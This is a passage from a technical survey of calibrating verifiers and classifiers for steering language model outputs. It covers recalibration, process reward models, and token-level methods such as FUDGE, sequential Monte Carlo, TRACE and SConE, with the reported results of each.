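A language model's probabilities can also be compared with a known posterior. In *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026), a probability model generates 520 synthetic financial scenarios, so the exact probability of each of three market states, given the evidence, is known. Dixon gave the evidence to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini and read the probabilities they assigned to answers naming the states. The error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 when two distributions are identical), averaged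 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini's raw probabilities and 0.151 for GPT-4o-mini's. After a correction fitted on 240 scenarios, it fell to 0.039 and 0.037, respectively, on 100 new ones.

The raw probabilities also gave almost no indication of how uncertain the answer was, given the evidence. A companion paper, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), measures this uncertainty with entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. The correlation between the entropy of the probabilities and the entropy of the true posterior was about zero before the correction and 0.74 after it.

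The companion paper also compares phrase probabilities with probabilities that the same model printed as numbers. On 200 records of market commentary, the phrase probabilities picked the right label 88.5% of the time and the printed ones 81.5%. The phrase probabilities also had a lower Brier error and log loss. These results don't contradict Hu's finding that stated confidence is better calibrated, because Brier error and log loss also depend on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

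### Verifiers of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores a language model's solution after each step. Developers often read the score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer from that point. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) checked this reading by having six language models write solutions to mathematics problems. At each step, the language model continued its solution eight times, and the share of correct continuations served as an estimate of the true probability.

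The table gives calibration errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong open process reward model. MATH500 is a subset of MATH, and AIME is a harder competition. The "After" errors were measured after Park and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on continuations of 500 other problems from MATH.

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
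| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error came from overestimation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, scores that were too high accounted for 97% of the Brier error. The errors were largest for the weakest models on MATH500, but for two of the strongest on AIME. This may be because the weakest models' attempts at AIME problems are easy to recognize as wrong, while a stronger model's wrong solution can look convincing.

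The lowest figure in the table, 0.004, is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt. A verifier that always returned 0 would do about as well.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) tested the same reward model with the same six language models and found much larger errors on AIME, from 0.56 to 0.77. Its own correction reduced these to between 0.09 and 0.42. A simplified version of Park and colleagues' method, which trained only a new output layer, left them between 0.42 and 0.55. Both papers found that the scores are too high, but their results differ on how far recalibration can correct them on problems harder than those used to fit it.

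### Why calibration is lost on new text

Texts with the same score are usually a mix of easy and difficult cases, so changing the mix can make the score wrong even if the classifier stays the same.

Moving from human text to model text changes the mix of texts that receive a given score. *C3TG* (Li, Yang et al., 2025), for example, trained classifiers on material that included social media posts and online comments, then used them to score stories written by the language model Llama 2. Suppose that 5% of human comments without swearing are toxic, and a classifier that relies on swearing gives every such comment a toxicity probability of 0.05. A language model trained not to swear can still write insults. If 20% of its replies to provocative prompts are toxic and none contains swearing, the classifier still gives each reply 0.05, a quarter of the true rate.

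Text of this kind appears in one of Hu's benchmarks, ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about groups of people. One statement, which contains no slur, is that disabled children should be barred from public schools. OLMo-2-7B, one of the judges, did not flag it.

The share of texts with the attribute can also change, which is how a Perspective score of 0.7 could correspond to an 11% chance of toxicity. But none of these measurements isolates the effect of switching from human to model text, because the benchmarks also differ in their topics and labels. A test that did isolate it would have the same raters label human and model answers to the same prompts.

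Calibration can fail again when the developer replaces the language model. A process reward model scores a partial solution from the problem and the steps so far, without information about which model will write the rest. If a strong model would finish a half-written solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, no single score is right for both.

New prompts have a similar effect, as the rise in errors between MATH500 and AIME shows. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets held out from training, the best combination still had an average calibration error of 0.206.

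Even the layout of a judge's prompt can affect its judgments. Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, the judge switched between mostly raising false alarms and mostly missing harmful content. In Dixon's tests of two models, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases when the prompt was reworded, but in only 71% and 81% when the evidence was placed before the definitions of the states. Developers therefore need to recheck calibration after editing a judge's prompt, even if the edit adds no information.

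### How recalibration works

Recalibration replaces each score with the rate at which texts with that score have the attribute. Because the soft posterior reweights the base distribution, the developer should measure this rate on the base model's own outputs:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will receive, and generate several outputs for each.
2. Score the outputs with the verifier, and have people or an exact checker label them.
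3. Fit a curve that converts scores into observed rates.
4. Test the curve on outputs for other prompts.

High-scoring texts may be rare in such a sample, but conditioning will make them common. The developer can label extra high-scoring texts without biasing the curve, as long as they choose randomly among texts with similar scores.

For unfinished text, calibration labels can come from continuations. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the first few tokens of a response to estimate the risk that the full response will be unsafe. Its calibration targets come from 16 continuations of each opening, generated by the language model that wrote the opening.

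The simplest curve is temperature scaling, which replaces the sigmoid of z, the classifier's raw output, with the sigmoid of z/T. Hu chose T to minimise log loss on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With T = 9, scores of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.62 and 0.38. But a score of 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct a verifier whose scores are all too high.

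Platt scaling adds a second parameter, b, and uses the sigmoid of az + b, where a stretches or compresses the log-odds and b shifts them all by the same amount. A shift is exactly the right correction when only the share of texts with the attribute has changed. In the Perspective example, where the share of toxic texts fell from half to 5%, b is log(5/95), or about −2.9.

Dixon's correction extends this idea to three states and can change which state is most likely. As a result, the share of estimates that put the highest probability on the right state rose from 65% to 81% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 72% to 80% for GPT-4o-mini. Temperature scaling can't raise this share because it never changes which option is most likely.

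Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower rate. Suppose equal numbers of texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their observed rates are 5%, 20%, 15% and 60%. The rate falls between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both groups their average rate. The new scores are 0.05, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.6. Histogram binning is cruder because it divides the score range into fixed intervals and gives each text the observed rate for its interval.

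Both methods are risky for rare attributes. If none of the 50 labelled texts with the lowest scores has the attribute, the fitted rate for that range is exactly 0, and a soft constraint will remove every text that scores in that range. Setting a small minimum score avoids this. Platt scaling never returns exactly 0, but it relies on its assumed curve where there are few labels.

All these methods apply the same curve to every text, so they can't correct a score that corresponds to different probabilities for different prompts. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning all worked poorly on AIME. They instead fine-tuned the reward model to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step.

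Ma and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and trained a separate network on its internal state. This network predicts a distribution over the success probability, and they use its average as the new score. They caution that the network can't produce meaningful estimates if the reward model's original ranking is unreliable.

### Whether recalibration improves the text

Temperature and Platt scaling normally preserve the order of the scores, so best-of-N picks the same text after recalibration as before. The soft posterior does change, and if the verifier was overconfident, recalibration weakens the steering.

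The overconfident politeness verifier doubles the log-odds, so temperature scaling with T = 2 restores the calibrated scores exactly. The share of polite replies falls from 72% to 64%, but the average score now accurately estimates that share.

Temperature scaling changes low scores in almost the same way as the guidance exponent. When f is close to 0, dividing its log-odds by T is nearly the same as raising f to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 9 acts like a guidance exponent of 1/9. A developer who tuned the exponent on raw scores therefore has to tune it again after recalibration.

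A Platt shift can also weaken steering away from toxicity. If f is 1 minus the toxicity score, correcting a text's score from 0.7 to 0.11 raises its weight from 0.3 to 0.89. The new weight matches the estimate that 89% of such texts are harmless, but more of the toxic ones are generated too.

Accurate probabilities have a clearer benefit when they determine how much text to generate. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes log(0.01)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 44 when p is 0.1. Park and colleagues used this formula to decide how many solutions to generate, up to 64. The reward model's raw scores overestimated the chance of success so much that Llama-3.2-1B generated only about one solution per MATH500 problem and answered 23% correctly. With cautious estimates from the recalibrated reward model, Llama generated about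 41 solutions per problem and answered 46% correctly, compared with 48% when it always generated 64. The original reward model selected the final answer in each case, so the improvement came from generating more solutions.

*C3TG* contains the most direct test of how classifier calibration affects controlled text. The system writes a story with a requested mix of attributes, such as joy at 0.9 and humour at 0.85. It generates a draft by combining language models trained on different attributes. Seventeen classifiers, covering emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity, then score the draft, and a language model turns the results into rewriting instructions.

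The system rewrites text to minimise an energy, which is a weighted sum of the distances between the classifiers' scores and their targets. The energy also includes penalties for changing attributes that a given rewrite was supposed to leave alone. The system stops when the energy falls to 0.025 or it runs out of rounds. If it runs out of rounds, it returns the text with the lowest energy.

To degrade the classifiers' performance, Li and colleagues retrained them with 20% of the labels changed at random and, in a separate test, applied the original classifiers to legal text, which was unlike their training data. Alignment is the percentage of generated texts that meet every requested attribute threshold.

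| Condition | Classifier accuracy | Calibration error | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, familiar text | 92.4% | 2.1% | 90.8% |
| 20% label noise | 89.1% | 6.4% | 88.2% |
| Label noise, then temperature scaling | 89.1% | 2.3% | 89.6% |
| Legal text | 87.5% | 7.1% | 86.0% |
| Legal text, then adaptation on 500 samples | 88.9% | 2.5% | 88.4% |

Label noise lowered alignment by 2.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling, fitted on 1,000 validation samples, then cut the calibration error by 64% and recovered 1.4 of those points. Classifier accuracy stayed at 89.1%, so the gain must come from the change in the size of the scores, which the energy compares with a numerical target. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model, hardly changed in any condition.

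On legal text, adaptation recovered half of the 4.8 points lost. But it involved training the classifiers further and also raised their accuracy, so better calibration may account for only part of the improvement.

If the classifiers that guide the rewriting also decide whether a story counts as aligned, recalibrating them changes both the stories and the test they must pass. Human raters or separate classifiers would be needed to confirm that the stories improved.

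The experiment also doesn't show how a soft posterior would respond to the same label noise, because C3TG searches for a low-energy text and doesn't sample from p(x)f(x)/μ. Flipping 20% of yes-or-no labels at random turns a true probability f into 0.2 + 0.6f. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would be underconfident, whereas most of the verifiers described above are overconfident. For the complaint replies, the scores would become 0.26, 0.5 and 0.74, and the share of polite output under the soft posterior would fall from 64% to 52%. That is a drop of 12 points, compared with 2.6 in Li and colleagues' test.

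The nearest parallel is in image generation. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) fine-tuned a classifier with a penalty for miscalibration and improved the guided images by about 3% on FID, a measure of how closely generated images match real ones. In their account, an overconfident classifier is almost certain of the class while the image is still noisy, so its gradient nearly vanishes and gives the remaining steps little guidance.

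## Estimating the probability before the text is finished

Acceptance sampling scores only finished texts, so the model has to generate every failing text in full. When the attribute is rare, it takes less compute to steer the model while it is still writing, by changing the probability of each next token. The exact rule for doing this depends on the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text so far. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a real language model, and practical methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

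### The exact rule for the next token

The prefix probability, F(s), is the average of f(x) over all the ways the language model might finish a partial text s. It equals the verifier's score when the text is finished and the base rate, μ, when the text is empty.

To get the rule, add up the soft posterior p(x)f(x)/μ over all texts that begin with s. The language model produces such texts with total probability p(s), and their average score is F(s), so the sum is p(s)F(s)/μ. This is the probability that a text drawn from the soft posterior begins with s. Dividing the same expression for s followed by token v by the expression for s gives the probability of v as the next token:

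q(v | s) = p(v | s)F(sv) / F(s)

The software multiplies each token's probability by F, the prefix probability after that token, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Over a whole text, the F in each step's numerator cancels the F in the next step's denominator, which leaves p(x)f(x)/μ. Sampling token by token this way therefore gives exactly the soft posterior, without rejecting any texts.

Suppose a model answers a complaint in two words. The first is "Great" or "No", each with probability 0.5. After "Great", the second word is "question" with probability 0.2 and "excuse" with probability 0.8. After "No", it is "problem" with probability 0.7 and "refunds" with probability 0.3. The table below lists the politeness score of each finished reply.

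The prefix probability of "Great" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26, and that of "No" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.13 and 0.345, which add up to μ = 0.475. After rescaling, the first word is "Great" 27% of the time and "No" 73% of the time. If it is "Great", the second word is "question" with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

### Scoring the unfinished text directly

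Running the verifier on the partial text as if it were finished is a shortcut that can give the wrong probabilities. "Great" alone sounds friendly and "No" alone sounds curt, so the verifier might return 0.8 and 0.3. The first word would then be "Great" 73% of the time, which is almost the reverse of the right answer.

| Reply | Base probability | Score | Soft posterior | First word scored on its own |
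|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great question | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Great excuse | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| No problem | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| No refunds | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The shortcut gets the second word right, because by then the reply is finished and its score is correct. But the model has usually already chosen "Great" as the first word, and the most likely continuation is rude. The average score is 0.70, compared with 0.79 under the soft posterior.

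The verifier's errors on single words are only part of the problem. A program that enforces valid JSON is never wrong about whether a partial text can still become valid, yet it can leave partial texts with the wrong probabilities. Suppose two openings are equally likely, and the model goes on to produce valid JSON 90% of the time after the first and 1% of the time after the second. Both can still become valid, so the program blocks neither, and each keeps its 50% probability. Conditioning on validity would give the first opening about 99%.

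*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between rescaling at every step and rescaling once per complete text. The two give the same distribution if the score for each partial text is its prefix probability, which the paper calls its expected future potential.

### Why the exact sum is out of reach

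With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each candidate for the first token of a twenty-token reply has about 10^89 possible continuations. F(s) is the average of F(sv) over the next token v, so it can be computed by working backwards from complete replies, but this saves work only when many prefixes share the same value. A language model's predictions depend on every earlier token, so in general each prefix needs its own calculation.

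The developer could instead sample some continuations and average their scores. The estimate is correct on average, but the software has to repeat the sampling for every candidate token at every step. Sampling also works badly for rare attributes. If a yes-or-no verifier would accept one continuation in a thousand, a sample of 100 contains no accepted continuations 90% of the time. The estimate is then 0, which rules out the token. To reduce the typical relative error to 10%, the developer would need about 100,000 continuations for that one token.

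### A classifier trained on prefixes

FUDGE shifts computation from generation to training. Yang and Klein take finished, labelled texts, cut each one off at every position, and give each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. A polite reply of twenty tokens becomes twenty training examples, all labelled polite, including one that contains only the first token.

A classifier trained on these pieces minimizes its cross-entropy loss by predicting, for each prefix, the fraction of texts starting with it that have the attribute. In the two-word example, it would learn to give "Great" a probability of 0.26, even though the word looks friendly. Earlier methods of this kind mostly checked whether the text so far already had the attribute.

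The learned share is right only for the source of the training texts. If people wrote them, the classifier learns how people finish a sentence that begins with "Great", and the language model may finish it differently. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats FUDGE's training method as one of several ways to learn the same function, and specifies that the continuations should come from the base model. Yang and Klein did this for their couplets, sampling 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium. They trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, and multiplied the three probabilities.

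The couplets show how looking ahead helps place a rhyme. One opening line ended in "I fear", so the reply needed a rhyme on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the right place. All three requirements were met by 44% of FUDGE's completions, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on similar data. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the automatic checker was rather narrow. Steering made the text less natural, raising perplexity from 44 to 71.

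A prefix classifier must predict both how the text will continue and how the verifier would score the finished text. Weng and colleagues object that such a classifier is difficult to train reliably, and that each new attribute usually needs another one. The method also has no way to correct a bad estimate, so errors at successive tokens can build up.

### Weighted populations of partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo does correct bad estimates. The software keeps a population of partial texts, each with a weight, and repeats three steps:

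1. Extend each partial text by one token.
2. Multiply its weight by the ratio of its new estimated prefix probability to its previous one.
3. Draw a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts are copied and poor ones disappear, then reset the weights to be equal.

At the last token, the verifier's score for the finished text replaces the estimate. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, using a similar amount of computation to beam search.

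The last step corrects misleading early estimates by cancelling them out. Suppose we generate 1,000 two-word replies using the misleading estimates of 0.8 for "Great" and 0.3 for "No". After the first resampling, about 727 replies begin with "Great" and 273 with "No", which is far from the correct proportions. The model then adds the second word, and we weight each finished reply by its score divided by the earlier estimate. "Great question" gets a weight of 0.9/0.8, or 1.1, while "No problem" gets 0.9/0.3, or 3. Multiplying the number of each reply by its weight and rescaling gives 0.19, 0.08, 0.66 and 0.06, which is exactly the soft posterior.

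The run also estimates the base rate. The average weight was 0.55 at the first step and 0.864 at the second, and the estimate is their product, 0.475. Zhao and colleagues call the intermediate estimates twists, and they show that the base-rate estimate is right on average whatever twists are used. The optimal twist is the prefix probability, up to a constant factor at each position.

The quality of the estimates still matters. With ten replies instead of 1,000, five starting with each word, there is a 4% chance that the first resampling removes every reply that begins with "No", and later weights can't bring them back. For simple weighting without resampling, Loula and colleagues cite a result that the number of texts needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one that generates the texts.

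Better estimates can also improve the first step. The software can extend each text using the next-token rule with the estimated prefix probabilities, rather than the base model alone. If the estimates are exact, all the weights stay equal and a single text is enough. FUDGE is roughly this method with only one text, so it depends on the estimates being good.

#### Learning the estimates

Zhao and colleagues train a network to provide the twists. Their contrastive method raises the estimates for the openings of texts drawn from the soft posterior and lowers them for openings that the current estimates make likely. The two adjustments balance when the estimates produce each opening as often as the soft posterior does. The loss is a KL divergence that heavily penalises missing any text in the target distribution, because they want to avoid discarding openings that would have ended well.

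Training needs examples from the soft posterior, but producing those examples is the purpose of the method. One solution is to generate a text from the base model and then draw a label at random from the classifier's probabilities. The text is then an exact sample from the posterior for that label. A book review labelled negative, for example, can train the estimates for negative reviews, so every text can be used. This doesn't help if the developer wants only one rare label. For that case, Zhao and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo with the current estimates to produce approximate examples.

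They can also be used to measure how close a sampler is to its target. The logarithm of the estimated base rate is too low on average. Planting one exact sample from the soft posterior in the population and keeping it through every resampling makes the average too high instead. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the output and the soft posterior, in both directions. A low toxicity rate can't show that the sampler is close to its target, because a model that writes the same harmless sentence every time also has a low toxicity rate.

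#### Results on code and molecules

Loula and colleagues use hand-written checks instead of learned estimates. They apply fast checks, such as whether a token fits the grammar of a programming language, in the extension step. They use slower checks, such as running the unfinished program on a test case, to adjust the weights. The weights also correct for the blocking problem described above. If the allowed tokens had only 1% of the probability at some step, the partial text loses 99% of its weight.

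They tested the method with populations of ten, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the Python task and 8-billion-parameter ones for the rest.

| Task | Base model | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Python for data science (accuracy) | 21% | 41% |
| Database queries in SQL (accuracy) | 53% | 62% |
| Inferring an agent's goal (accuracy) | 6% | 42% |
| Designing molecules (drug-likeness, 0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.58 |

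Most of the improvement came from the compute-intensive checks and the resampling. On its own, correcting the weights for blocked tokens raised SQL accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7% and drug-likeness from 0.19 to 0.23, and made no significant difference to goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that blocking tokens distorts the distribution less in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

Resampling during generation saved a lot of computation. On three of the four tasks, the full method used a tenth as many candidate texts and did at least as well as a version that weighted only finished texts. The computationally heavy checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

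Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output was to the target distribution, using one representative problem per task. Methods without the correction were significantly further from the target on all four problems. But these targets come mostly from pass-or-fail checks, so the results support the sampling method more than the use of fractional scores.

### TRACE: an exact sum over a simpler model

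Computing the exact sum is infeasible because a language model's next token depends on the whole text so far. Weng and colleagues still generate the text with the language model but use a much simpler model to look ahead.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model, which assigns a hidden state to each position in the text. TRACE uses 4,096 possible states. Each state depends only on the previous state, and each token depends only on the state at its own position. Weng and colleagues fit this model to 10 million texts sampled from the language model. For GPT-2 Large, this took about 18 hours of sampling and two hours of training on one graphics processor. The same fitted model can be used for every attribute.

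The verifier has to be simple too, which is why TRACE uses a product of token weights, each between 0 and 1. To look ahead from position t, let B_t(z) be the expected product of the weights of all later tokens, given that the current state is z. After the last token nothing remains to multiply, so B is 1. The software then works backwards:

B_t(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) × W(z′) × B_(t+1)(z′)

The sum runs over the possible next states z′, and W(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ produces. Each position needs only 4,096 values, because all prefixes that end in the same state have the same probabilities for the text that follows. The software computes the table once per attribute and reuses it for every text.

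Suppose there are two states, calm and angry. Tokens from the calm state have an average weight of 0.99, and tokens from the angry state have an average weight of 0.8. Calm is followed by calm 90% of the time, and angry is followed by angry 70% of the time. With one token left, B is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.97 for calm and 0.86 for angry. With two tokens left, B is 0.93 for calm and 0.77 for angry.

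During generation, TRACE updates the probability of each state after every candidate token, uses those probabilities to average B over the states, and multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens already written. Suppose "and" and "but" both have weight 1, and the current state would be calm with probability 0.9 after "and" but only 0.4 after "but". With two tokens to go, their prefix probabilities are proportional to 0.92 and 0.83. Although neither word is toxic, TRACE makes "but" about 9% less likely relative to "and" because "but" is more likely to lead to toxic text.

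The calculation involves no sampling, and generation takes only about 1.1 times as long as without steering. The result is still approximate, because the sum is exact only for the hidden Markov model's predictions and a verifier that ignores context, both of which are cruder than what they replace. When Weng and colleagues compared classifiers on toxicity, the product of weights had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386 against the reference scores, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier.

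#### Detoxification results

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of which tend to elicit toxic text. GPT-2 Large continued each of 10,000 openings 25 times, and the Perspective API, which had also supplied the training scores, scored the continuations for toxicity. The second column of the table gives the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

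| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Average of worst scores | Perplexity | Diversity of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.4% | 0.385 | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 0.302 | 13.0 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 0.180 | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 0.187 | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, reshaped while generating | 1.6% | 0.163 | 29.8 | 0.85 |

DPO, which trains the language model itself on pairs of better and worse texts, matched TRACE on toxicity but reduced diversity. On Gemma-2B, a more recent model from Google, TRACE lowered the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 23% to 2%, while DPO lowered it to 6%. Perplexity rose from 15.8 to 17.7 with TRACE. When its hidden Markov model was fitted to 1 million texts instead of 10 million, TRACE did slightly worse, at 3%.

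Weng and colleagues conclude that a crude classifier with exact lookahead can beat a better classifier with inexact lookahead. The table is consistent with that, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The FUDGE figures come from another group's experiments, and FUDGE's unusually low perplexity and diversity suggest repetitive text. TRACE also learned from scores that Weng and colleagues had deliberately distorted.

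#### Better results from distorted probabilities

The distortion has the same form as Platt scaling, but it is meant to make steering stricter rather than to calibrate the classifier. For training, Weng and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of each non-toxicity score by 10 and added 3, which turns a score of 0.2 into 0.00002, 0.4 into 0.26 and 0.5 into 0.95. The classifier therefore learns something close to a yes-or-no label, with the cut-off near a toxicity score of 0.57, whereas the evaluation counted texts as toxic from 0.5.

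The fitting method also gives more weight to errors on low scores, which is appropriate when ratios determine the output. It minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and target scores, so predicting 0.5 for a text with a target of 0.1 adds about seven times as much to the loss as predicting 0.5 for one with a target of 0.9.

The last row of the table shows the results of a second reshaping, applied to the prefix probabilities during generation. Raising this reshaping's multiplier from 1 to 1.8 steadily lowered toxicity and raised perplexity, so a developer can change the multiplier to adjust the steering strength without retraining.

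The experiment rewarded low toxicity, whereas the soft posterior should keep some doubtful texts, so these results don't mean that distorted probabilities are better estimates. Under a soft posterior based on Perspective's raw scores, a text with a toxicity of 0.6 would keep at least 40% of its original probability. Toxic output could fall tenfold only if the toxic continuations had an average score above 0.9, which is unlikely for ordinary web-style text. Even the 2.6% figure therefore reflects much stronger steering than the soft posterior requires, and the extra reshaping makes the steering stronger still.

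The improvement may have another cause. A hidden Markov model gives blurry predictions, and a product of token weights misses much of what makes a text toxic, so their combined estimates may differ too little from one token to the next. Stretching the estimates could restore some of the missing contrast. Comparing TRACE with acceptance sampling on the same scores could separate this effect from that of stronger steering. The comparison would take little compute here, since most of GPT-2's continuations are harmless and would be accepted at the first attempt.

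Reshaping during generation also changes the target in a way that is hard to describe. The next-token rule works because each prefix probability is the average of those that follow it, and reshaped values generally aren't. In the two-word example, squaring the prefix probabilities of 0.26 and 0.69 makes "Great" the first word 12% of the time. A guidance exponent of 2 means squaring the scores of the finished replies and then averaging, which makes it the first word 23% of the time. A developer who wants a particular exponent has to apply it to the finished scores before averaging.

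### SConE: one continuation and a gradient

TRACE can't use an ordinary neural verifier, because the backward calculation needs a product of token weights. SConE, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, keeps the neural verifier and approximates its average score near a sampled continuation. At each step it takes these steps for each of the ten most likely next tokens:

1. Write a rough continuation. The software drafts 25 tokens and then revises blocks of them with a masked language model, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides. This is quicker than having the main model write careful continuations.
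2. Build a distribution over similar texts. For each position in the continuation, the masked model gives the probability of every possible token, given the other tokens in the sample. SConE treats the positions as independent, so the probability of a nearby text is the product of these numbers.
3. Run the verifier on the sampled continuation and compute its gradient with respect to the tokens' embeddings.
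4. Use the gradient to estimate the average score over the nearby texts.

The last step uses a first-order approximation, which treats the verifier as a straight line around the sample. If y is a nearby text, s the sampled one and e the average embedding of a text's tokens, then:

f(y) ≈ f(s) + ∇f(s) · (e(y) − e(s))

Averaging both sides over the nearby texts leaves one unknown, the average of e(y). Because the positions are independent, the software can compute it exactly by averaging the token embeddings at each position. The estimate therefore needs only one verifier run instead of a sum over an enormous number of texts. Suppose embeddings had a single coordinate, the sample scored 0.70 with a gradient of 2, and the average embedding was 0.25 for the nearby texts and 0.30 for the sample. The estimated prefix probability would be 0.70 + 2 × (−0.05), or 0.60.

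A first-order approximation fails when words interact. If the sampled phrase is "not bad", changing "not" to "very" lowers the score, and so does changing "bad" to "good". The approximation adds the two effects and predicts that "very good" scores lower than either change alone, when it actually scores highest of the four phrases. The estimate also covers only texts close to one sample. If a token could lead to either a compliment or an insult, and the two are worded very differently, the estimate depends on which one the sample happened to contain.

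It is also unclear how SConE uses its estimates. Ahmed and colleagues describe multiplying each token's probability by the estimate and rescaling, as the exact rule requires. But their printed algorithm passes the estimates through a softmax, which would multiply by the exponential of the estimate. Tokens with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 would then differ in weight by a factor of 2.2, not 9. The exponential has the practical advantage of keeping weights positive even when a first-order estimate falls below 0. But it changes the target distribution, as using f(x) instead of log f(x) as a reward does.

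#### Results against best-of-N

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE on Llama-3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, with 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. For each opening, each method generated ten continuations of up to 25 tokens. Best-of-N generated ten candidates for each continuation and kept the least toxic. The same RoBERTa classifier guided the generation and scored the output for toxicity.

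| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Average of worst scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.25% | 0.37 | 12.2 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75% | 0.05 | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0.02 | 14.9 |

Of the 400 openings, 11 led to a toxic continuation with best-of-N and one with SConE. The difference is real but small next to the improvement best-of-N had already made, and SConE takes far more computation. With ten candidate tokens at each of 25 positions, it evaluates the verifier and its gradient at least 250 times per continuation, while best-of-N evaluates the verifier ten times and needs no gradient. Ahmed and colleagues didn't report how well best-of-N does with a comparable amount of computation.

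The advantage was much clearer when they steered towards toxicity instead. Best-of-N produced a toxic continuation for 37% of the non-toxic openings, and SConE did so for 88%. Best-of-N can only choose among texts the base model generated, and ten attempts often contain nothing toxic. SConE can favour an unlikely word early on and build from there. Its text was less natural, with a perplexity of 23.9 across all openings, compared with 14.0 for best-of-N.

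A third test, on positive film reviews, is hard to interpret because the text and the table give different figures for best-of-N. According to the text, the lowest score among ten reviews averaged 71% with best-of-N, and SConE improved on this by about 14 points. The table lists 15% for best-of-N and 84.5% for SConE.

The text's figures are probably more accurate than the table's. The table gives unsteered reviews an average score of 57% and best-of-N reviews only 61%. But it also implies that, for 95.5% of openings, at least one of ten unsteered reviews scored above 80%, so picking the best of ten should give an average of at least about 76%. SConE still leads in the text's figures, but by 14 points instead of 69.

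## How errors in the estimates accumulate token by token

Practical methods for steering unfinished text use an estimate of the prefix probability, which is always somewhat wrong. The error distorts the choice of the next token, and a text of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 such choices. An error in the score of a finished text affects the calculation only once, however long the text is.

Total variation distance is a convenient measure of the accumulated error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common.

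### An error in the final score

Suppose the natural logarithm of the verifier's score is always within δ of the logarithm of the correct score. If δ is 0.1, every score is within about 10% of the correct one. Raising the scores to the guidance exponent γ multiplies the logarithmic error by γ, so each text's weight is wrong by a factor of at most e^(γδ) in either direction.

In the worst case, the weight is too high by that factor for every text in some set and too low by that factor for every other text. The odds of getting a text from the set are then e^(2γδ) times too high. This changes the probability most when the odds should be e^(−γδ) and become e^(γδ). The set's share then rises from 1/(1 + e^(γδ)) to e^(γδ)/(1 + e^(γδ)), so:

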